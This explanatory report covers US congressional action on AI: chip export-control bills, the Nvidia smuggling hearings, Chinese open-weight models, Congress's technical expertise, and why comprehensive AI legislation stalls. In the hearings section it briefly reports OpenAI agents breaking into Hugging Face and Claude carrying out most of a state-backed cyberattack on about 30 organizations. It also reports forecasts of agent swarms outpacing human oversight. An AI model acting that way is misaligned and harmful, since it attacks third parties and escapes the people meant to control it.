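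Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act soon after Trump approved the H200 sales. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced chips to China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared this review process to the one for arms sales.

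Congress would rarely succeed in blocking a sale, because the president could veto the resolution and his own administration would usually have approved the sale. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three attempts in 2019. The version headed for the defense bill has a stronger provision that would need no further vote. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

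The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. The Senate version, led by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government if a chip had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Data travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers could delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. If they left the chip disconnected, officials would know it was missing but not where it had gone.

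A location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Malaysian data center. Export controls were written for goods that cross borders, but a rented chip stays where it is. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of access. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington tightened the rules. Enforcement would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, which is difficult when a Chinese firm rents through a company registered in another country. The AI OVERWATCH text headed for the defense bill also covers remote access, so some regulation of it could become law even if the Remote Access Security Act lapses.

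The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, particularly those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt controls similar to American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

### The defense bill and the Nvidia hearings

In July 2026, three of the bills (AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH) went into a large package of amendments to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate had not yet voted on the package. The defense bill the House passed that month had no matching provisions, so the chip measures depended on private negotiations between the two chambers.

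According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), a scandal in November put more pressure on the negotiators. In Nash's account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner based in Singapore. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. American authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nash writes that Jensen Huang stepped down but returned by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him.

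House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

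Huang said Nvidia had followed the rules and did not know that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", Hashim and colleagues reported. The accusation matters legally because US export rules treat a seller who knows that diversion is highly probable, and ignores it, as knowing about the diversion. The Chip Security Act would give companies regular evidence of where their chips are, making it harder for them to claim ignorance.

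The senators also wanted to know what the government had told Nvidia. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to the three bills shortly before the hearing began. Faisal reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, and Trump has to sign it.

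### The case against chip controls

Nvidia has long argued that if American companies stop selling chips to China, Chinese customers will buy from Chinese rivals such as Huawei, which will use the money to improve. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued for keeping the world dependent on American technology, and in January he opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Supporters of export controls reply that China is trying to replace American chips anyway, so sales would help it train better models in the meantime.

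Sales figures partly support both sides. Licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Roll Call reported. Banning those sales would cost Nvidia little, but sales that small can't have made China very dependent. Nvidia earned more in China from weaker chips, $2.4 billion last quarter, according to Faisal.

Nvidia has also said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. That statement is weaker evidence than it was before the hearings, because Nvidia did not know where some of its chips went and so can't be sure who uses them.

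The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September that tracking chips would make foreign customers distrust American products. That worry is reasonable, because customers may think a government that can locate a chip is close to being able to switch it off. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software, which can support US government audits. Nvidia will now find it hard to argue that customers would never accept tracking, though they may trust its system more than one designed by regulators.

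The White House is instead concerned with who makes export decisions. A spokesman told Roll Call that the administration runs the "most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that President Biden had let critical technology go abroad. A president who controls export licenses can offer them in talks with Beijing, which many supporters of the bills want to prevent. During Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September, Warren argued that Congress should set chip policy by law rather than leave it to negotiations.

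Allies have also objected. The Dutch government opposed the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The negotiators have since softened the bill so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chip controls don't address the Chinese models that Americans already use. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published a report on open-weight models from China. They found that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

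IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes some of the committees' examples. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use the models.

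Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of customers' data reaching China. The models could still have security flaws or hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss. The chairmen compared the trend to American phone companies' reliance on Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing can't take back weights that an American company has already downloaded, although it could withhold later versions. But a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because developers can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

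*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models. An approval rule that discouraged open releases could conflict with that goal.

Moolenaar had already tried to restrict the government's use of Chinese models. He and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, under which a federal council would list AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could use listed systems only under exceptions such as research. Congress has enacted a narrower version in the fiscal 2026 defense act's rules against DeepSeek.

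Senator Hawley proposed a much broader separation of American and Chinese AI in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones. His bill would ban importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China, and doing joint research with Chinese institutions. Read literally, the import ban could apply to an American who downloads a Chinese model, and the maximum prison sentence would be 20 years.

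### Why have the China bills moved further?

Competition with China gives both parties something to agree on. At the December hearing, Warren called for reining in AI development, but said that whatever people thought about regulation, she had not met an American in either party who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Johnson, who opposes new rules for AI developers, also favors limiting China's access to chips.

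But citing China is not enough to pass a bill. Hawley's decoupling bill would go furthest against China and has not advanced, probably because it would also restrict ordinary American researchers and businesses. Mitt Romney's proposal to review frontier models before release lapsed despite its title, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed even though it does not concern China.

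The chip bills have practical advantages over safety bills. They would mostly extend a licensing system that the Commerce Department already runs, so Congress does not have to create a regulator or decide what makes a model safe. They also don't displace state laws, so they avoid one of the main disputes between the parties. Their largest costs fall on a few chip and equipment companies, whereas safety bills would regulate how American developers build and release their products.

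The GAIN AI Act failed despite having most of these advantages. It had bipartisan sponsors, and the Senate passed it as part of the previous defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, Lawfare reported. The White House had not commented on the current chip bills when the scandal broke. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bills, said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) that siding with Nvidia would now be "costly" for the administration. The scandal may explain why the bills have survived the kind of private negotiations that ended the GAIN AI Act, but it can't explain all of their progress, since Senate Republicans had agreed to include them months earlier.

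## Does Congress have the expertise to oversee frontier AI?

Congress has enough expertise to ask AI companies good questions, but not enough to check the answers itself. It has no office that tests frontier models, and in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies in depth. Members rely mostly on hearings, private briefings and what developers choose to tell them.

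### Hearings on frontier risk

After the Judiciary hearings of 2023, the same subcommittee heard from people who had left the companies. The witnesses on 17 September 2024 were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; and former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders testified that artificial general intelligence might arrive in as little as three years. He also said, which chief executives had not volunteered, that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models.

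Eight months later, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect workers who report such problems. Congress has not passed it.

The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May 2025 was mostly about staying ahead of China. Ted Cruz, the chairman, questioned Sam Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency two years earlier, but now said requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Cruz announced at the hearing that he would write the bill that became the SANDBOX Act.

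Two House hearings that year dealt with AI and national security. On 25 June the select committee on China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two policy experts. Clark said the company expected transformative AI by about the end of 2026, and asked for more federal testing and tighter chip controls. The committee's leaders introduced their No Adversarial AI Act the same day.

On 17 December, two House Homeland Security subcommittees questioned Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. The company had reported that Chinese state hackers attacked about 30 organizations using its Claude model, which carried out most of the operation. The committee had asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Graham probably knew more about the technical details.

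The main hearing on loss of control came on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators from both parties had already sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

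Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs a small research nonprofit, was one of the witnesses. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50 percent that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that automated research could involve swarms hundreds of times larger than the roughly one thousand agents in the Hugging Face attack, with people depending on AI-written explanations of what the swarms were doing. If that happens, oversight will be even harder for Congress, because the executives it questions may not fully understand their own companies' research.

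This was one witness's forecast, and the senators had no independent body of their own to assess it. Hawley responded by pressing for liability, which would let courts deal with harm without Congress first deciding whose forecast is right.

### What Congress can compel

Witnesses can decline a committee's invitation, but a subpoena orders them to testify or hand over documents. Anyone who ignores a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress and imprisoned for up to a year. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker against a company that the administration wants to protect. Lying to a committee during an investigation is a crime even if the witness is not under oath.

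In November 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of Discord, Snap and X to testify about child safety, and enlisted US marshals to serve the subpoena on Discord's chief executive. All three appeared. By contrast, the company witnesses at the hearings on frontier AI risk came voluntarily. Altman was free to stay away in September, although he had been due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in July, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

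Committees have used more pressure over chips than over models. *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary during its Nvidia inquiry, and that senators next wanted testimony from other Cabinet officials and Nvidia's board. Smuggling is easier to investigate in one respect, because investigators can look for a specific violation of an existing law. A developer that releases a poorly tested model may not have broken any federal law.

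The minority party in Congress usually can't issue a subpoena on its own. Democrats gain the power to do so on 3 January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' stated plans for using it. The plans from late November were largely about Nvidia and the officials who dealt with it.

Hearings also create a public record, so anyone can compare what Altman said about licensing in 2023 with what he said in 2025. Private meetings leave much less to compare. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of Schumer's Insight Forums. Senators still use closed sessions. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders arranged one for 16 September 2026 with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had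 investigated the Hugging Face breach. Senators may admit ignorance more readily in private, but the public can't judge what senators were told.

Congress can subpoena documents and testimony, but someone still has to understand them. Suppose a developer truthfully tells a committee that its testers could not get a model to help design a pathogen. That result is reassuring if specialists tried for months with the model's safeguards switched off, but it means little if they tried for a weekend with the safeguards on. A senator with five minutes for questions may not know to ask how the testing was done.

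### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own staff for this kind of work. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members did not want to depend on the executive branch for technical advice about programs the executive branch was promoting. The office opened in 1974 and had about 200 staff by the early 1990s. Its last full annual budget was about $22 million, which is more than $45 million in today's money, or about three times CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026.

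A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director. A typical study took one to two years:

1. A committee asked for a study, often with the support of both its chair and its senior minority member.
2. OTA's staff wrote a plan and a budget, and the board voted on whether to go ahead.
3. A small team from several fields did the research and hired outside specialists for particular questions.
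4. A panel of experts and affected groups criticized the drafts. The panel did not have to agree with the final text, so no company or campaign group could veto a finding.
5. The board voted to release the report, which set out several policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports and papers. One from 1983 found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

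Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending before cutting anyone else's. They ended OTA's funding in 1995, which saved about 1 percent of the legislative branch's budget, and reduced House committee staff by about a third. Critics said the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it leaned toward Democrats, a suspicion dating from its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program in the 1980s. Having a board split equally between the parties did not protect the office, because the majority party could still refuse to fund it.

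### What Congress uses now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began doing technology assessments in 2002. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of about 50 people, which grew to more than 100 within a few years. The team has published assessments of how companies train generative AI and how the technology affects people and the environment. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background reports.

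| | OTA, before 1995 | GAO | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, all on science and technology | More than 3,000, with over 100 on the science and technology team | About 600, covering every subject |
| Main work | Long studies of policy options | Audits of agencies, plus technology assessments | Quick answers, briefings and background reports |
| Who leads it | A director chosen by the bipartisan board | The comptroller general, who serves for up to 15 years | A director chosen by the Librarian of Congress |
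| Access to information | Its board could issue subpoenas | A legal right to most federal agencies' records, but generally not to AI companies' | Public sources and voluntary cooperation |

GAO is well placed to check whether agencies are doing what Congress told them to do. It has examined the Pentagon's understaffed AI oversight office, and it could also examine how CAISI chooses its tests or whether a new regulator meets its deadlines. It is much less able to find out what a private developer knows about an unreleased model.

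Neither body replaces technical staff in members' own offices. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff to cover every subject and answer constituents, so the person who handles AI usually handles several other issues. About a decade ago, Travis Moore, the founder of the fellowship program TechCongress, could identify only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. TechCongress has since placed more than 100 technologists in Congress for temporary terms.

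Fellowships that place experts in Congress are useful but depend on outside money. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed fellows in offices working on AI rules, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leading AI companies. Fellows may give impartial advice regardless of who pays them, but members would have less reason to worry about bias if Congress paid more experts itself.

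Some members have technical training of their own. Besides Obernolte and Lieu, they include Don Beyer, who began taking machine learning classes while in office. All three have sponsored major AI bills, so expertise does seem to influence who writes legislation, but it hasn't produced agreement about what the legislation should do.

### Should Congress bring the office back?

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a board. Members have tried several times. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment from Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to provide $2.5 million. A House committee approved $6 million the next year, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Senators Thom Tillis and Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a bill in 2019 to bring back a faster version of the office.

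Chris Van Hollen revived the idea in November 2026 as part of his campaign to lead Senate Democrats. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he wants an office independent of the executive branch. The Commerce Department's treatment of CAISI helps his case. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Congress had no direct way to restore that source of information. The White House could not stop an office that reported to Congress from publishing its work.

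The case for relying on GAO and CRS is that both already exist and are larger than OTA ever was. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question at Congress's request, recommended in 2019 that Congress strengthen them and add a small science advisory office instead of recreating OTA. A new office would compete with them for the same few specialists. It might also be too slow, since developers could release several generations of models during one study.

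That last objection is strong for a question such as whether a particular model can write cyberattacks, but weaker for questions that change more slowly, such as who should pay independent auditors or whether computing power is still a good way to decide which models a law covers. Congress has argued about the auditor and computing power questions without a thorough neutral study of the options.

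OTA's old method would suit those questions better than an audit because it gave members of both parties a say in what to study before anyone knew the answer. The board's subpoena power could also matter. A subpoena requires a majority vote, so on an evenly divided board at least one member would have to vote with the other party. That would make a subpoena harder to get but also harder to dismiss as partisan.

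A revived Office of Technology Assessment could not test frontier models without computing power, secure facilities and access to the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does that work and has some of the specialists. Congress would probably do better to give CAISI a legal right to test models and give congressional experts a right to see the results, including classified ones.

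### A committee for AI

Several Democratic senators want a new committee to work on AI full time. On 29 September 2026, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for one with subpoena power, bipartisan leadership and a mandate to recommend legislation (Sen. Ruben Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

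In a letter of 19 November (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), Hickenlooper proposed his select committee and asked the next majority leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Giella reports that Van Hollen wants his joint committee to hear a range of expert opinions and develop bipartisan bills, since AI affects every standing committee in the Senate.

The influence of any of these committees would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor, which most joint committees can't do. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could send bills to both chambers, and its members and staff became experts on nuclear technology. They also became strong supporters of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977 after years of complaints that it did more to promote nuclear power than to question it. An AI committee could develop the same problem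 if its members came to see American AI companies' success as their responsibility.

A committee without that power can still be effective. The House created its select committee on China in January 2023, and the committee held its first hearing seven weeks later. Its leaders then wrote the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. This worked because the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, agreed with it and approved it unanimously.

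Committee chairs have often resisted new committees. When House Democrats set up a select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The Democrats who will take over Senate committees in January have a similar interest in keeping AI bills in their own committees. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with them, to be ready in January. A new committee would need time to hire staff and settle its jurisdiction, and members could cite it as a reason to delay bills that are already written.

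Cruz has raised a different concern, about bills that skip committee work. On 29 September Warner asked for the Senate's unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

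Public hearings in a bipartisan committee would address Cruz's complaint about haste and secrecy, but not his objection to a powerful regulator. His own AI bill with Thune and Klobuchar was also still secret at the time. He might have some influence over whether a select committee is created, because the Senate would normally create one by a resolution that opponents can filibuster.

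## Why has Congress passed no comprehensive AI statute?

Comprehensive AI bills have failed mainly because party leaders can keep them off the floor and because the House and Senate seldom want the same version. Disagreement over state laws makes both problems worse. The filibuster, industry lobbying and President Trump's opposition also matter, but each accounts for fewer of the failures.

It is also normal for Congress to leave major issues unresolved. The political scientist Sarah Binder estimated that it did so with almost three-quarters of the most prominent issues on its agenda in 2011 and 2012. Most AI bills stalled too early to show what would have blocked them later, so the best evidence comes from four other technology bills that got further.

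### Four bills that came close

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the personal data companies could collect and made large companies assess their algorithms for harm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. Both no votes came from California Democrats, who objected that the bill would largely replace their state's strong privacy law. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, raised the same objection and never scheduled a vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and did not take it up.

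Two years later Cantwell negotiated a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce. House Republican leaders opposed it, partly because it would have let people sue companies. The sponsors removed sections on civil rights and algorithms, which lost them the support of civil rights groups without winning over the leaders. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the markup on 27 June 2024, minutes before it was due to start.

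The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, and a House committee approved a weaker version that September. Speaker Mike Johnson had concerns about free speech and did not hold a vote before that Congress ended.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, from Senators Klobuchar and Grassley, would have barred the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over competitors'. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said it lacked 60 votes and never held a floor vote on it.

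The table compares these bills with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which did become law:

| Bill | Furthest point | Would it override stronger state laws? | Could individuals sue? | Large technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Approved by a House committee, 2022 | Mostly yes | Yes | Divided |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Approved by a House subcommittee, 2024 | Mostly yes | Yes | Divided |
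| Kids Online Safety Act | Passed the Senate, 2024 | No | No | Divided |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Approved by committees in both chambers, 2021–22 | No | No | Mostly opposed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Became law, 2025 | No | No | Mostly supportive |

Members have kept working on all three subjects. The latest privacy proposal is the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act, which had a House hearing in June 2026. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that supporters wanted one national standard, while critics said the bill would weaken stronger state laws and favor large technology companies. On competition, Giella reported that Chris Van Hollen said the American Innovation and Choice Online Act deserves full consideration in the Senate.

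Child safety legislation has advanced furthest. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 to 117. The bill includes a version of KOSA and requires parental controls for AI chatbots. It calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms but does not impose a duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). A Senate committee approved the stricter KOSA on 5 August (Campbell, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*, 2026). By October, members in each chamber were refusing to compromise on the duty of care.

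### The filibuster, leaders and committees

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), an influential book on gridlock, explains why a majority may not be enough to change the law. If the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the lightest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest, a stricter law needs the 41st senator's vote, because ending debate takes 60 votes. If that senator prefers current law, the bill fails even if 59 others support it.

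The filibuster may have stopped the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, although its supporters disputed Schumer's vote count. KOSA passed the Senate with 91 votes but died in the House, which has no filibuster. Neither privacy bill reached the Senate floor.

Members also disagree about several AI issues at once, including state laws, lawsuits and who should run the tests, so the ranking by how strict they want the rules to be is incomplete. Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz are both conservative Republicans, but Hawley wants mandatory testing and Cruz wants waivers from existing rules. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found both parties divided internally. Such divisions are common on other subjects too. James Curry and Frances Lee concluded in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that a majority party's priorities fail more often because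 its own members disagree than because of a filibuster.

Leaders' control of the schedule fits the four bills better. Pelosi, Schumer and Johnson each declined to hold a vote on a bill that a committee had approved, and opposition from House Republican leaders helped stop the fourth in committee. According to Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), leaders use this power to block bills that most of their own party opposes. Leaders may also want to spare members a difficult vote. Some Senate Democrats in close races in 2022, for example, did not want to vote on the platform bill.

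House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, as they did in November 2025 on releasing the Jeffrey Epstein files. But signing one usually means defying party leaders, so few petitions succeed.

In the Senate, one senator's objection can force the majority leader to spend several days on the votes needed to end debate. Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent shortly before the 2026 election recess, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). The bill probably could have passed with enough time, but Congress had other work. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business such as a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, 2026).

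Differences between the House and Senate have obstructed legislation as much as congressional leaders have. Binder's research identifies these differences as a major cause of gridlock, and they affected three of the cases here. Senator Cantwell would not accept the House's 2022 privacy bill, House leaders would not accept the Senate's KOSA, and senators now reject the KIDS Act. An AI bill could likewise pass one chamber easily and be rejected by the other.

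Overlapping committee jurisdictions are a weaker explanation. Three of the four bills got through their main committees, and the fourth failed because of opposition to its content rather than a dispute between committee chairs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed even though it combined a new crime, normally a Judiciary subject, with rules for online platforms. Overlap could still matter more for a comprehensive AI bill, which would concern more committees than any of these bills. It may also discourage members from writing one, which would not show up in a list of failed bills.

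### State laws and lawsuits

The standard bargain on technology bills gives companies one national rule and consumers a right to sue. The two privacy bills included both, but many Democrats did not want to give up California's law, and Republican leaders did not want more lawsuits.

Disputes over preemption and lawsuits can't fully explain why these bills failed, because KOSA and the platform bill had no provisions on either and failed anyway. The KIDS Act is a more useful test because its sponsors changed their position on preemption. A House committee approved the bill on a party-line vote in March 2026, with a clause overriding more state law. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated a version that lets states pass stricter laws, which helped the bill win the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track House procedure. However, Cantwell and other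 senators still opposed it over the duty of care.

Agreement on preemption can therefore get a bill through one chamber even if members haven't settled how strict the federal rule should be. A floor may also protect people less than it seems to. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that social media companies could use the House bill as a defense in lawsuits over harm to children. Pallone replied that states would have explicit authority to impose their own duty of care.

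The same dispute arose in September 2026, when Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill. Cruz objected partly because it offered no solution to the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", Roll Call reported. Warner had made the bill as short as possible to avoid such fights, but leaving out preemption gave Cruz another reason to block it.

Delay makes this problem harder because more states come to have a law to defend. Five states had broad consumer privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022, and 22 had them by June 2026. The spread of differing laws also gives companies more reason to want a national standard, but Congress has not agreed on one.

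### Industry lobbying

Lobbying best explains the failure of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta opposed it, and they and their trade groups spent tens of millions of dollars on lobbying and advertising while it was pending. The bill would have imposed large, certain costs on a few companies and spread smaller benefits over many businesses and customers, a situation in which opponents are usually better organized than supporters.

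But when Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they found that a side's resources were a poor guide to its success, partly because there were often wealthy groups on both sides. Defenders of existing policy had a much clearer advantage, since they have to block a change only once.

KOSA fits that pattern. Microsoft and X supported it, while trade groups representing Meta and Google opposed it, and 91 senators voted for it anyway. If the companies helped stop it, they did so in the House, where they needed to persuade only a few leaders. There is little public evidence of such influence. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) included a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg after a meeting in Thune's office in March 2026, which shows that he had access but not what he asked for or got.

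Groups outside industry have also opposed legislation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026) urged the Senate to reject the bill as an attempt to control people's browsing and private messages. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Its sponsors therefore could not count on civil society and labor groups to support it against industry objections.

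In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight, and Congress still did not act. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a simple lobbying explanation. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this. But the requests may mean less than they seem to, because a chief executive can support regulation in general while the company's lobbyists oppose a particular audit rule, and AI companies disagree about what the rules should be. Campaign spending gives members of Congress another reason to care what these companies want.

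### The president and Republican leaders

After those warnings, Republican leaders took the following positions in mid-September, according to Roll Call:

- President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.
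- Speaker Johnson said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated and that companies could police themselves. He also argued that a moratorium would help China.
- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was still working on a bill with Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction".
- John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not see a proposal close enough to agreement for a vote. He pointed to the short time left before the recess and to other priorities.

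Thune wanted a bill of some kind, while Trump and Johnson saw little need for one. Sloan and Jalonick (2026), in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation. Trump and Congress are not rushing*, described Trump as leading the opposition and Johnson as largely deferring to the White House. Senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

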